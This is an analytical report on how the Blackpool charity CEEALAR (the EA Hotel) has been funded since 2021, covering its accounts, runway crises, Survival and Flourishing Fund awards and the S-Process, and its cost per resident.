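# How CEEALAR (the EA Hotel) Has Been Funded Since 2021

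## What is CEEALAR, and what does it cost to run?

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR), formerly the EA Hotel, is a charity in Blackpool, a seaside town in north-west England. It gives free or subsidised room, board and workspace to people working on effective altruism projects. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and carry out the ways of helping others that do the most good. Their concerns range from global health and animal welfare to catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival, including those advanced AI might cause. CEEALAR depends almost entirely on donations, and more than once since 2021 it has had only a few months' money left.

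Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist who had made good money from cryptocurrency, opened the hotel in Blackpool in 2018. Colbourn wrote in *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years* (2018) that he had bought a 17-bedroom building for £130,000 and would pay for the first year himself. Donors were to cover the residents' expenses after that. According to the hotel's team in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 1* (2019), Blackpool lost its holiday trade when foreign travel became affordable, but many of its hotels never got permission to become homes, so they stood empty and sold for very little.

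The EA Hotel took its new name when it applied for charitable status. "Hotel" sounded too much like a business, the team wrote in *The EA Hotel is now the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, and they wanted the non-profit purpose to be obvious. They also stopped subsidising people who were "earning to give", meaning taking well-paid work in order to donate from it. CEEALAR became a registered charity on 3 June 2020, according to its Charity Commission entry. Colbourn ran the charity as executive director until 2025, when he stepped down to work on slowing the development of AI but remained a trustee. He also bought the derelict building next door, renovated it at his own expense and had given it to CEEALAR by August 2024. With both buildings, the charity can host about 30 people at once, compared with between 14 and 18 before.

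### The people who stay

CEEALAR calls residents grantees if it pays for all or part of their stay. The grant is mostly a room, vegan food and the running of the house. Some grantees also get a stipend for other living costs, but stipends came to only £2,994 in 2022/23.

Colbourn at first offered stays of up to two years. According to its current application page, CEEALAR offers grantees an initial six weeks, which can be extended by up to three months at a time to a maximum of a year. Grantees pay between nothing and £900 a month on a sliding scale. People can also come for a short visit, or stay as "patrons", who pay £30 a night or more to help subsidise the other residents. There are usually 15 to 20 residents, many of them early in their careers or changing direction. Residents in October 2023 included a physicist moving into AI safety research and two people, one from banking and one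 from tech, who had just won funding to start a British branch of ML4Good, which runs short intensive courses in AI safety.

AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, was a large part of the residents' work from early on. According to CEEALAR's *EA Hotel Fundraiser 7* (2019), about half of the residents up to then had focused on AI safety or other risks to humanity's survival, and they accounted for about 45% of the days people had spent there. In 2023, the operations manager estimated that AI safety alone was the focus of between a third and a half of guests at any one time. He was answering questions on the Manifund crowdfunding page that now carries Colbourn's appeal *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (2025).

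The hotel was nonetheless open to every cause within effective altruism until late 2023. CEEALAR then announced, in *CEEALAR's theory of change* (2023), that it would focus on people working to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as those from advanced AI and pandemics. It explained that more than 95% of recent applicants were already working on such risks. (That category is wider than AI safety, so comparing the 95% with the earlier figures wouldn't show a trend.) A former guest who worked on global health was disappointed, and asked whether the trustees thought other causes mattered less. CEEALAR replied that the change mainly reflected its applicants "and our (potential) funding sources".

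From September to December 2024, CEEALAR focused all its outreach and programming on AI safety, a period it called "AI Winter" in *CEEALAR 2024 update* (2024). Its plans for 2026 included a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people.

### Runway, and the crisis of 2019

An organisation's runway is the number of months it can keep operating on the money it holds, at its current rate of spending. A charity with £60,000 in the bank that spends £10,000 a month has a runway of six months. If its spending rises to £15,000 a month, the same £60,000 lasts only four. An estimate of runway therefore depends on both the money held and the monthly cost, and the monthly cost is usually less certain.

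CEEALAR faced a funding crisis in late 2019. On 25 October it published *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5* (2019), subtitled "Out of runway!". Eleven days later it reported about £9,500 in new donations and about £4,000 in backdated payments from residents. It also lowered its estimate of its costs to about £5,100 a month, so it expected its money to last about three months, until the start of February 2020. The new £13,500 would cover just over two and a half months of those costs, so CEEALAR can't have had much in the bank before the appeal.

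### Running costs from 2019 to 2023

The £5,100 is a rather low base for measuring later growth. CEEALAR began the appeal with a figure of £5,700 and lowered it when residents' backdated payments came in, so £5,100 seems to be what the hotel cost after residents had paid their share. In January of the same year, the team had quoted about £10,000 a month for a full house of around 20, but that was closer to a budget than a record of spending. The hotel actually spent about £110,400 in its first eighteen months or so, or a little over £6,000 a month, which is probably the fairest starting point.

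Costs climbed in 2022. British gas and electricity prices jumped, and the old building needed so much work that CEEALAR took no new grantees from mid-May to the end of July. It also raised its managers' pay to about the UK median salary, then £31,286, plus a room and food worth about £6,000 a year. Colbourn had advertised the manager's job in 2018 at £20,000. CEEALAR said it needed the increase to attract and keep staff, who had often been overworked.

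The filed accounts in CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2021/22* and *Annual Report 2022/23* show where the extra money went. The charity's financial year ends on 31 October.

| Item | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £57,039 | £83,469 | +46% |
| Direct expenses | £21,849 | £39,896 | +83% |
| Repairs and maintenance | £13,665 | £22,056 | +61% |
| Light, power and heating | £14,139 | £21,828 | +54% |
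| All spending | £132,763 | £196,162 | +48% |

Wages account for about two-fifths of the increase, and energy for only an eighth. The accounts don't break down "direct expenses", but these presumably include food and other costs of looking after guests. The house was half shut for part of 2022, but it was about 80% full from March 2023, and the building next door was ready that spring. Some of the increase therefore came from hosting more people rather than from inflation.

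In November 2023, while appealing for new donors, CEEALAR said on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, that it cost £12,500 a month to run, with an average of 20 grantees in residence. That is about twice the monthly spending of the hotel's first eighteen months. But the charity had just spent £196,162 over twelve months, or about £16,300 a month. Excluding all repairs, the average was still £14,500. Accounting effects don't explain the difference either, because the charity's cash fell over the year by exactly the amount of its deficit, £11,655, so the recorded costs were real payments.

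The following year's average was about £13,800 a month, much nearer to the appeal's figure. CEEALAR was most likely quoting the rate it expected to spend from then on, perhaps after deducting what residents paid. But its runway estimates fit the higher rate better. At the end of October 2023 it held £68,821 in cash, enough for five and a half months at £12,500 a month or a little over four months at £16,300. The trustees reported four months.

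### The filed accounts

CEEALAR's income and spending are on public record for four financial periods. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* for the charity runs to October 2024, and the Open Charities page for the *Centre For Enabling EA Learning & Research* gives the same totals to the pound. The last two columns below are calculated from those totals.

| Period ending 31 October | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Average spending per month |
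|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £214,224 | £211,632 | +£2,592 | £17,600 (£12,400 if the period was 17 months) |
| 2022 | £154,646 | £132,763 | +£21,883 | £11,100 |
| 2023 | £184,507 | £196,162 | −£11,655 | £16,300 |
| 2024 | £284,498 | £165,577 | +£118,921 | £13,800 |

The register has no earlier accounts, so the first row may cover the 17 months since registration in June 2020. That would better explain the spending, because the pandemic had cut grantees to as few as four and the house did not fill up again until the end of 2021.

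The large surplus in the last row is from a year in which CEEALAR received two significant grants and Colbourn handed over the second building. The register's totals don't separate money from property, so if CEEALAR counted the building as income, part of that surplus was never available to spend.

CEEALAR's balance sheets show a debt that its appeals to donors did not mention. At the end of October 2022, and again a year later, the charity owed £89,649 on a "directors' loan account", which normally means money lent by someone in charge of the organisation. The accounts don't name the lender, though Colbourn, who founded the project and paid for its first year, is the obvious candidate. The loan is listed among debts due within one year, and on both dates it was larger than the charity's combined cash and cryptocurrency. Yet in the same two annual reports the trustees wrote "We have no debts."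 Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask for the money back. If the lender had demanded repayment in October 2023, CEEALAR would have had no runway. The accounts put its net worth at the end of that month at £122,585, but this included the original hotel, valued at £135,000. Without the building, CEEALAR owed about £12,400 more than it held.

### Dependence on a few grants

Twenty residents paying the current maximum of £900 a month would bring in £18,000 a month, more than CEEALAR's average monthly spending in any of the periods above. But the charity looks for people who could not otherwise afford to do the work, so charging everyone the full rate would shut out most of the people it exists to serve. In 2019, Colbourn's team hoped that successful former residents would eventually fund the place through regular pledges, and thought this might take three to five years. Their pledges have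 not come close to covering the budget. At the end of 2025, Colbourn put all funding from outside institutions, including patrons and alumni, at 16% of the budget.

The rest has to come from foundations, and few of them fund this kind of work. In 2021/22 grants made up £99,306 of CEEALAR's £154,646 income. By then the charity had named only two foundations among its supporters. One was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises the evaluation of grant applications for donors, chiefly the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. The other was the FTX Future Fund, which ended when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. That left SFF, which turned CEEALAR down a year later. The charity then wrote in *CEEALAR is funding constrained* (2023) that it had lost its largest single donor and that its existence was at risk.

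CEEALAR pays wages and heating bills every month, but a foundation grant arrives in one payment, often covers about a year, and may not be renewed. The trustees described their income as "blocked into significant grants", which made it hard to keep reserves steady. They wanted at least six months' reserves and preferably twelve. Reserves fell below six months before a large grant came in May 2022, and again before the next rescue in April 2024.

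## What has the Survival and Flourishing Fund given, and how does it decide?

SFF has run nine general grant rounds since the start of 2021, and CEEALAR won an award in three of them. The first award was $82,000, the second was $224,000, and the third was $646,000, with another $239,000 on offer if the charity can raise money elsewhere.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund". Its donors, whom it calls funders, make most of the grants themselves. Tallinn has contributed to every award CEEALAR has received through the fund. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave part of the first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined for 2026 and supported more than half of the projects on that year's list, but not CEEALAR.

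The awards below are from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) list of grants. Most of the round totals and estimates are from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Round | Award to CEEALAR | Whole round | SFF's estimate beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | $61,000 (Tallinn) and $21,000 (McCaleb) | $9.76m | $9m–$10m |
| 2021, second half | none | $9.61m | $8m–$12m |
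| 2022, first half | none | $8.06m | $5m–$10m |
| 2022, second half | $224,000 (Tallinn) | $10m | $8m |
| 2023, first half | none | $21m | $10m |
| 2023, second half | none | $21.29m | $9m–$21m |
| 2024 | none | $19.86m | $5m–$15m |
| 2025 | none | $34.92m | $10m–$20m |
| 2026 | $646,000, plus a matching pledge of up to $239,000 (Tallinn) | $63.64m | $14m–$28m |

SFF has recommended $952,000 in outright awards to CEEALAR, about two thirds of it in 2026. CEEALAR has presumably received the $306,000 from the 2021 and 2022 rounds, because SFF reports the totals for those rounds as money distributed. It may not have received the 2026 money yet, because SFF reports that round's total only as money it expects to be distributed. The matching pledge is less certain, since CEEALAR gets none of it until it finds other donors.

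The 2022 award of $224,000 was worth roughly £180,000 at 2023 exchange rates. If CEEALAR received all of it in the year to October 2023, the grant made up nearly all of the charity's income for that year.

### From application to award

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It begins with a form, which also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant. These grants are faster, and most successful applicants receive the money within a month of being approved. Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers chooses the speculators, who approve these grants.

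A Speculation Grant is also the normal way into the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have one, though an evaluator can occasionally add another application. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. That figure excludes applications that never reached the evaluators.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its evaluators recommenders. Twelve took part in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Six worked on the Main Track and three on each of two specialised tracks, one for fairness and one for freedom. The Freedom Track's recommenders included Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI.

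For each application, a recommender estimates how much each additional dollar would be worth (a marginal utility function), rather than scoring the application out of ten or voting on it. For example, the first $50,000 might be worth a great deal because it keeps a charity open, while the dollar after the first $500,000 might pay for something merely useful. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their figures during the round.

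The funder then states, in a similar way, how much it is worth to let each recommender direct another dollar. A funder who trusts one recommender more can let that person direct more of the money. SFF's software combines the two sets of figures, simulates many ways of delegating the money, and produces an amount for each applicant. The funder can then adjust the results and make grants that the process did not endorse. A round takes six to eight months, and SFF pays out the main awards only after announcing them.

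### Why one enthusiast can be enough

As a simplified example, suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts three recommenders equally, so each directs $100,000. The applicants are a hotel that could use $80,000 and a research lab that could use all the money. Each recommender gives each dollar to whichever applicant they think will use it better.

| Recommender | Value of a dollar to the hotel | Value of a dollar to the lab | Gives the hotel | Gives the lab |
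|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Chloe | 2 | 6 | $0 | $100,000 |

The hotel gets all the money it could use, although two of the three recommenders think poorly of it. If the funder had averaged their opinions first, the hotel would have scored about 4.7, below the lab's 6, and received nothing.

Now suppose three new recommenders run the next round, and each values a dollar to the hotel at 5 and a dollar to the lab at 6. The hotel's average score rises from 4.7 to 5, but its award falls from $80,000 to zero because none of them ranks it first.

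SFF intends its system to generally favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and says the results do not represent the group's average opinion. In 2025 it recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers to AI safety work on research projects. All of that came from the three Freedom Track recommenders and none from the other two tracks. SFF also recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation.

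In 2025 SFF added an artificial recommender whose figures were the average of the other recommenders', but it accounted for only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

This design suits CEEALAR because the charity wants to help people whose promise is hard to document, and a committee that needed broad agreement might never choose to fund it. But CEEALAR's income can also depend on who happens to be evaluating. SFF changes its recommenders every round and warns applicants that earlier funding doesn't guarantee more.

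Grants to some other organisations have varied more than those to CEEALAR. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, received $1,159,000 in the first half of 2023, $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, received $1,207,000 in the first half of 2021 and $5,000 in 2026. The recommenders can't be the only cause of these changes, because the organisations' plans and needs will have changed too.

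Since 2024, SFF has also run only one general round a year, down from two a year from 2021 to 2023. A charity that misses out now has to wait about twice as long for another chance.

### The years without an award

CEEALAR is missing from the lists for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and from two earlier rounds. The only absence with a public explanation is the one in the second half of 2023, when the fund rejected CEEALAR.

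SFF was not short of money at the time. The round came to $21.29 million, including $9.62 million in grants organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Even without those grants, it was larger than the round that had given CEEALAR $224,000 a year earlier. SFF also had not ruled out paying for buildings where people meet and stay, because the same list includes $76,000 for Wytham Abbey, a residential conference venue near Oxford. The recommenders preferred other uses for the money, whatever they thought of CEEALAR.

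The other gaps, in 2024 and 2025, are harder to interpret and can't be assumed to be rejections, because SFF's award list covers only successful applications. CEEALAR may not have applied, it may have applied and received no Speculation Grant, or the recommenders may have considered its application and decided against funding it. In its appeal of late 2025, CEEALAR described its funding gap in detail but mentioned neither an application to SFF nor a refusal.

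### The 2026 award

Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and SFF expected to announce its recommendations in September. CEEALAR's $646,000 is more than twice its two earlier awards combined. At the exchange rate in CEEALAR's late-2025 appeal, that is about £490,000, enough to run the charity for well over a year.

It was also a large award for the round. Of the about 115 entries on SFF's 2026 list, only nine received more from Tallinn in outright grants.

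SFF had estimated that the round would distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but the total came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of that range. When SFF invited applications, it named Tallinn as the only funder. The individual awards add up to about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz, so Moskovitz's money accounts for most of the difference.

Including the pledge, CEEALAR's $885,000 is about 1.4% of the whole 2026 round and 2.6% of Tallinn's part of it. Its 2022 award was 2.2% of a round of about $10 million. CEEALAR's share of Tallinn's money was therefore only slightly higher in 2026 than in 2022, and most of the increase in dollars came from the larger amount available.

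Even so, CEEALAR received an award after several years without one, and several changes may explain why. The recommenders were probably different people, Colbourn had stepped down as director, and CEEALAR had added the AI safety fellowship to its plans. In the comments under its appeal, CEEALAR wrote that subsidising housing for self-directed people was "vague and hard to evaluate", whereas a fellowship gave funders something concrete to measure. The fellowship may have helped, but these changes coincided with a bigger pot, so there is no good way to tell which factor mattered most.

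### The matching pledge

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025. An applicant can ask to receive part of its award as a matching pledge, which the funder pays only in proportion to what the applicant raises from other people. The applicant chooses the matching rate, the fundraising target and the deadline.

CEEALAR's pledge reportedly has a matching rate of 2:1 and a deadline of 30 June 2027, one of the dates that SFF normally offers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* defines a 2x rate as the funder giving $2 for every $1 that the charity raises. CEEALAR must therefore raise $119,500 to receive the full $239,000, for a total of $358,500.

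Applicants who accept a matching pledge have a better chance in the S-Process. The software first works out what each applicant would receive without any matching. It then estimates how much more good the award would do once the outside donations are added, and increases the recommenders' figures for that applicant accordingly. A generous rate such as 2x earns a smaller increase because each dollar from the funder draws in less outside money. For CEEALAR, $119,500 of donations would add about 13.5% to an award of $885,000. The increase was probably about that size, so it can't be the main reason the award was so large.

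CEEALAR can claim matching money without reaching the full target. It can claim after the end of each quarter if at least $10,000 is due, which at 2x means raising $5,000. It has to send SFF copies of its donor acknowledgements, and SFF then checks that the donations qualify. Donations must reach CEEALAR after SFF announced the pledge and before the deadline, but donors can have promised them earlier and don't need to have heard of the pledge.

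Under one of the rules, donations do not count if they come directly or indirectly from a funder of the round, which for 2026 appears to include Moskovitz as well as Tallinn. A grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the foundation that Moskovitz finances, would therefore seem not to qualify. The same seems true of at least part of any grant from Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the S-Process and plans four rounds a year. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), its initial money comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others.

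CEEALAR's remaining options are other foundations and individual donors. If non-institutional sources supply 16% of its £270,000 budget for 2026, the same share as at the end of 2025, they will provide about £43,000 ($57,000), less than half of what it needs to raise. One sizeable grant from an unconnected foundation would cover the shortfall. Otherwise, CEEALAR will have to raise much more from small donors than it has so far.

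The pledge gives donors an incentive, but a $100 donation brings CEEALAR another $200 only if the charity would otherwise have fallen short of the $119,500 target. Tallinn could also decline to pay, since SFF describes its pledges as strong intentions rather than legal agreements.

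## How close did CEEALAR come to closing, and who kept it open?

CEEALAR came closest to closing in spring 2024, when it had enough money for just over a month. Its runway also fell to about four months in late 2022 and four months in November 2025. A different donor rescued it almost every time.

CEEALAR or its trustees made all the estimates below. They aren't strictly comparable, because the monthly cost behind them changed.

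| Date | Runway |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 6 months |
| Late 2022, before SFF's award | about 4 months |
| Late 2022, after SFF's award | 12 to 20 months, depending on plans |
| August 2023 | 6 months |
| November 2023 | under 4 months |
| Spring 2024 | just over 1 month |
| August 2024 | about 1.5 years |
| October 2024 | 12 months |
| August 2025 | about 10 months |
| November 2025 | about 4 months |

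### The pandemic and the FTX grant

In late 2019 CEEALAR expected its money to last until the start of February 2020, and little is on record about how it survived the rest of that year. In an undated GoFundMe appeal, *CEEALAR Fundraising*, Colbourn called the runway "moderate" and asked for enough to extend it to 12 to 18 months. He estimated that each resident cost about £6,000 a year, or £500 a month. By late 2022 the figure was £800 a month, so the appeal probably dates from 2020 or 2021.

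CEEALAR's income for the period ending October 2021 was £214,224. SFF's first award, worth about £59,000 at the time, would account for just over a quarter of that. No other foundation was funding the charity yet, so the rest presumably came from individuals. The following year's balance sheet implies that CEEALAR held about £67,000 at the end of October 2021, or about six months' costs, if it already owed the £89,649 directors' loan.

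In May 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave CEEALAR $125,000, the largest grant CEEALAR had received up to then. The fund was the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a well-known effective altruist. FTX collapsed that November because it could not repay its customers, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. CEEALAR (2022) wrote that it was "ashamed of the association". CEEALAR's accounts show £99,306 of grant income for the year, which is almost exactly $125,000 at that spring's exchange rate, so the Future Fund was probably the only foundation that paid CEEALAR that year.

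CEEALAR worried that it might have to give the money back. Under American bankruptcy law, the people winding up a failed company can try to recover payments it made before it failed (a "clawback"). Payments from the last 90 days are the most exposed, and CEEALAR's grant was older than that. But a commenter on the charity's post pointed out that the 90-day limit doesn't protect against every kind of claim. Creditors can also challenge an older payment if the company meant to cheat them, or if it was already insolvent and got too little in return. The second test is awkward for charities, because a donor gets nothing of financial value in return for a gift. However, the commenter thought a small grant to a foreign organisation might not be worth the legal costs of pursuing.

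No one seems to have claimed the grant back. CEEALAR reported it to the Charity Commission as a serious incident. In August 2023 its trustees planned to watch the case for six more years and then assume that the money was safe. Their next two annual reports mention neither a claim nor a repayment. The balance sheets for October 2022 and October 2023 also contain no provision for repayment, so CEEALAR was treating the money as its own.

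### SFF's second award and the forecast that went with it

CEEALAR had expected the FTX grant to last about a year, but by late 2022 it reported only about four months' runway. That estimate looks cautious, since the £80,477 it had in the bank at the end of October 2022 would cover nearly five months even at the following year's higher spending. The trustees later described it as six months' runway. CEEALAR may have been allowing for planned hires, or excluding FTX money that it might have to return.

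SFF's $224,000 ended that shortage. CEEALAR then forecast 18 to 20 months of runway at its current spending. It expected 12 to 15 months if it hired another full-time manager, overhauled its energy systems and expanded to 25 grantees.

A year later CEEALAR had less than four months of funding left, so the money was on course to last about 15 months in all. That is the top of the range for the expensive plan, although CEEALAR had carried out only part of it. The second building was ready in spring 2023 and the wage bill rose by almost half, but the accounts show no spending large enough for a new energy system.

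A fall in other donations may have mattered as much as the higher spending. In the year to October 2022, CEEALAR received £55,341 on top of its grant income. If all of SFF's money arrived the next year, everyone else gave only a few thousand pounds that year. The difference would have covered about three months' costs. Donors may have given less because CEEALAR had told readers in late 2022 that it was "not in imminent need of fundraising this giving season".

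### The winter appeal of 2023

After SFF turned it down, CEEALAR published an appeal, *CEEALAR is funding constrained*, in November 2023. It wanted to raise £25,000 over the winter, and Colbourn promised to match donations up to that amount. The combined £50,000 was meant to keep the charity going until the end of May 2024, so that it could apply for another round of grants.

These figures make sense if CEEALAR expected to keep spending about £16,300 a month, as it had over the previous year. Its cash would then run out in early March, and £50,000 would add three months.

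A reader asked what would happen to Colbourn's money if other people didn't give enough to use up the match. Colbourn replied that he would probably (90%) still pay enough to get CEEALAR to May, but put the chance at 65% if there was no evidence that enough other people thought it worth funding. He said the match was mainly for "social proof", because he didn't want to be "the only person who thinks that CEEALAR is worth funding". He admitted that his answer was subjective and "a bit of a cop out".

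The answer was unusually candid, and it makes the match look less generous to donors than the usual "your gift will be doubled". Colbourn estimated a 65% chance that he would cover the whole £50,000 if nobody else gave anything, which is worth £32,500 on average. If donors gave the full £25,000, he would add £25,000 and CEEALAR would have £50,000 for certain. Their £25,000 would then have increased the charity's expected income by £17,500, or 70p for each pound they gave. Their donations would have partly made CEEALAR's survival until May more certain and partly saved Colbourn money.

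The appeal seems to have worked. CEEALAR later reported that alumni and supporters had given it "several months of runway". It didn't publish the total or Colbourn's share, but the total can be roughly estimated from the dates. CEEALAR still had more than a month of runway when a large grant arrived in April 2024, so its money would have lasted until about late May. To last that long, it would have needed between £25,000 and £45,000 more than it held in October, depending on how much it cut its spending.

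### The rescue of 2024

The April grant was an emergency grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), meant to keep CEEALAR open until the end of the year. CEEALAR hasn't published the amount, but it was probably around £100,000, since seven months at that year's average spending of £13,800 a month would come to about £97,000.

CEEALAR might have stayed open for more than another month without the AISTOF grant. Colbourn might have kept paying, and the charity owned a building worth about £135,000 that it could perhaps have borrowed against. But Colbourn had only talked about keeping it open until May, and another grant round would have taken months. Without AISTOF, CEEALAR would have needed another donor willing to give as much or a much larger commitment from its founder.

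By August 2024 the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supports projects that build up the effective altruism community, had granted CEEALAR a further year's funding, reportedly $184,000 (about £140,000). That is a little less than a year's spending at the 2024 rate, so the figure is plausible. It would have been a big grant for EAIF. Besceli's *marginal funding at eaif* reports that the fund made 40 grants in 2024 worth $1.4 million, an average of $35,000, so CEEALAR would have received about 13% of the total.

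According to CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave CEEALAR a grant in the year to October 2024, but the fund lists no award to it between 2022 and 2026. The payment could have been a late instalment of the 2022 award or a Speculation Grant, or the trustees may have repeated the fund's name from the previous year's report by mistake.

Colbourn's largest gift of the period was the building next door, which he had bought in 2019. The accounts probably don't count it as income. CEEALAR's cash at the end of October 2023 plus the next year's surplus of £118,921 comes to about £188,000, which fits well with the 12 months' reserves the trustees reported in October 2024. If a building worth over £100,000 had made up most of the surplus, the charity would have had only about half as much cash.

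The extra rooms did not fill up at once. Grantees occupied an average of 56% of the space that year, against a target of 80%, and the trustees put this down partly to the shortage of money. A charity can't easily promise someone a three-month stay when it isn't sure it will be open that long. So CEEALAR was paying for a half-empty building when it most needed to look like good value.

### A new director and another shortage

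Early in 2025 Colbourn announced that he would step down as executive director to work on slowing AI development. He also gave $180,000, about ten months of CEEALAR's spending at the 2024 rate, to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Attila Ujvari replaced him in July 2025. By then Colbourn was also funding another cause, so CEEALAR could rely less on its founder to cover a shortfall.

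In August 2025 the trustees thought the charity was "in good shape". A "significant grant" earlier in the year, from a funder they didn't name, would cover its costs until mid-2026. CEEALAR's previous funding was due to last until the end of 2025, so the grant added about six months of funding and was probably worth about £80,000.

Three months later, CEEALAR (2025) told donors that it had only about four months' runway. The date its money would run out had moved from mid-2026 to around March, most likely because the new management was planning to spend more. If CEEALAR had enough money in August to last ten months at £13,800 a month, it would have had about £97,000 left by late November. That would last seven months at the old rate, but a little over four at £22,500 a month, the monthly average of its new £270,000 budget for 2026.

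CEEALAR put its funding gap for 2026 at £330,000 and described this as about 90% of its projected budget. That percentage is inconsistent with a budget of £270,000, since £330,000 is 122% of that amount. A 90% gap would imply a budget of about £367,000.

CEEALAR may have mixed up its currencies. It gave the budget in dollars as $355,000, and a gap of $330,000 would be 93% of that, which rounds to the stated 90%. If somebody then mislabelled the $330,000 as pounds and converted it to dollars, the result would be about $430,000, the figure in the appeal. The gap may instead have included reserves. CEEALAR wanted to extend its runway from four months to more than 18 by December 2026, and £330,000 would pay for nearly 15 extra months at the budgeted rate. That fits the target but doesn't explain the 90%, so a currency mistake seems more likely.

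### The roof

CEEALAR's most urgent request in November 2025 was £30,000 for the roof of its 19th-century building, which it said was at risk of collapse. Paying for the repair from its existing funds would have used more than a month of runway.

The roof work took place in April and May 2026 and cost £35,264. Torben, who took over CEEALAR's operations that October, said the charity had budgeted £28,000. Once the builders opened up the old roof, they also had to rebuild sections of wall and put in four extra roof windows.

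CEEALAR's Manifund page raised $7,201 (about £5,500) from 18 donors, less than a sixth of the roof bill. Some of this was not given for the roof, because CEEALAR had reused an older listing that asked for help with general costs. That listing had already raised $2,376 by January 2025, including $1,050 that Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen gave in 2024. At most $4,825 (about £3,700) therefore came in response to the roof appeal on that page. Torben wrote that all the donations went into general funds, which paid the roofers. CEEALAR also invited people to give through its own website, so the total raised for the roof may have been higher.

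### Who paid the bills in 2026?

CEEALAR expected to run out of money around March 2026, but SFF did not plan to announce its recommendations until September. The charity stayed open in the meantime and also paid for a roof. To do both, it would have needed £75,000 to £170,000 in new money by the end of September. The lower figure is based on CEEALAR continuing to spend at its 2024 rate, and the higher figure on it spending its full new budget.

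CEEALAR has not publicly said where this money came from. A Speculation Grant probably supplied some of it, since nearly every application that reaches SFF's evaluators has one. Applications closed in April, so the money could have arrived just as CEEALAR needed it. The rest may have come from Colbourn, other private donors or an unnamed foundation.

CEEALAR also lost most of its staff that year. Its executive director left in June 2026, less than a year after Ujvari took the job, and two more employees left in September. Torben called it "a near-complete change of our team" and apologised for leaving the roof appeal online for months after the work was finished. He gave no reasons for the departures. Money may have been a factor, since CEEALAR wrote in 2022 that its short runway made it cautious about hiring and left its staff overworked.

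In an earlier version of the Manifund listing, CEEALAR ranked funding shortfalls first by a wide margin among the things that might cause the project to fail, followed by major building repairs and a "failure cascade", in which one unfilled job wears out the remaining staff until they leave too. In 2026, it had a funding shortfall and a major repair and lost most of its staff, all within about nine months.

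### How long would the 2026 award last?

SFF's outright award is worth about £490,000. If CEEALAR also raises enough to receive the whole matching pledge, the total comes to about £764,000. The table shows how long each amount would last, ignoring other income and money already in the bank.

| Yearly cost | Award alone | Award, full pledge and matched donations |
|---|---|---|
| £165,600 (spending in 2023/24) | 36 months | 55 months |
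| £270,000 (stated 2026 budget) | 22 months | 34 months |
| £330,000 (if the "gap" was the whole budget) | 18 months | 28 months |
| £367,000 (if the gap was 90% of the budget) | 16 months | 25 months |

The £270,000 row is probably the best guide, because the currency mistake would explain the other figures without changing the budget. On that budget, if CEEALAR began spending the award in January 2027, the money would last until late October 2028, even if the matching appeal raised nothing. CEEALAR may spend less at first because it has so few staff left. But if SFF counts a Speculation Grant towards the final award, CEEALAR has already spent part of the $646,000 on its 2026 bills.

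## Is the case that CEEALAR makes to donors sound?

CEEALAR is cheap even on unfavourable assumptions, but it hasn't published the evidence donors need to judge how much good a stay does. Its best example of a success is real, though CEEALAR can claim only part of the credit.

In its November 2025 appeal, CEEALAR argued that funders sensibly prefer people whose credentials or past work clearly show their ability. This shuts out some people who are changing careers or have unusual ideas, and others never apply because they expect to be rejected. CEEALAR can afford to take a chance on these people because it spends so little on each of them. Its staff also see residents at work every day, so they can decide whom to keep on after a short first stay. Most residents may achieve nothing remarkable, but a few successes could justify the money spent on everyone else. CEEALAR called this a "hits-based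 approach" in an invitation to applicants.

The argument depends on how much a resident costs and how likely a resident is to produce something valuable. Suppose a resident costs $1,000 a month and an independent researcher on a grant costs $5,500. If one in four of these researchers produces something valuable, CEEALAR does as well per dollar as the grants if about one in 22 residents produces something equally valuable.

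### What does a resident cost?

CEEALAR put the monthly cost of a resident at about £800 in 2022, £625 ($750) in November 2023 and just under $1,000 in 2024. The £625 figure is £12,500 a month divided by 20 residents. CEEALAR called 20 its average, but its invitation to applicants, apparently from the following winter, gave a typical range of 12 to 20, so 20 looks more like full capacity than an average. The accounts also show spending above £12,500 a month. The table shows how much these assumptions affect the cost per resident.

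| Monthly costs | 20 residents | 16 residents | 12 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12,500 (2023 appeal) | £625 | £780 | £1,040 |
| £16,300 (2022/23 accounts) | £820 | £1,020 | £1,360 |
| £22,500 (2026 budget) | £1,125 | £1,410 | £1,875 |

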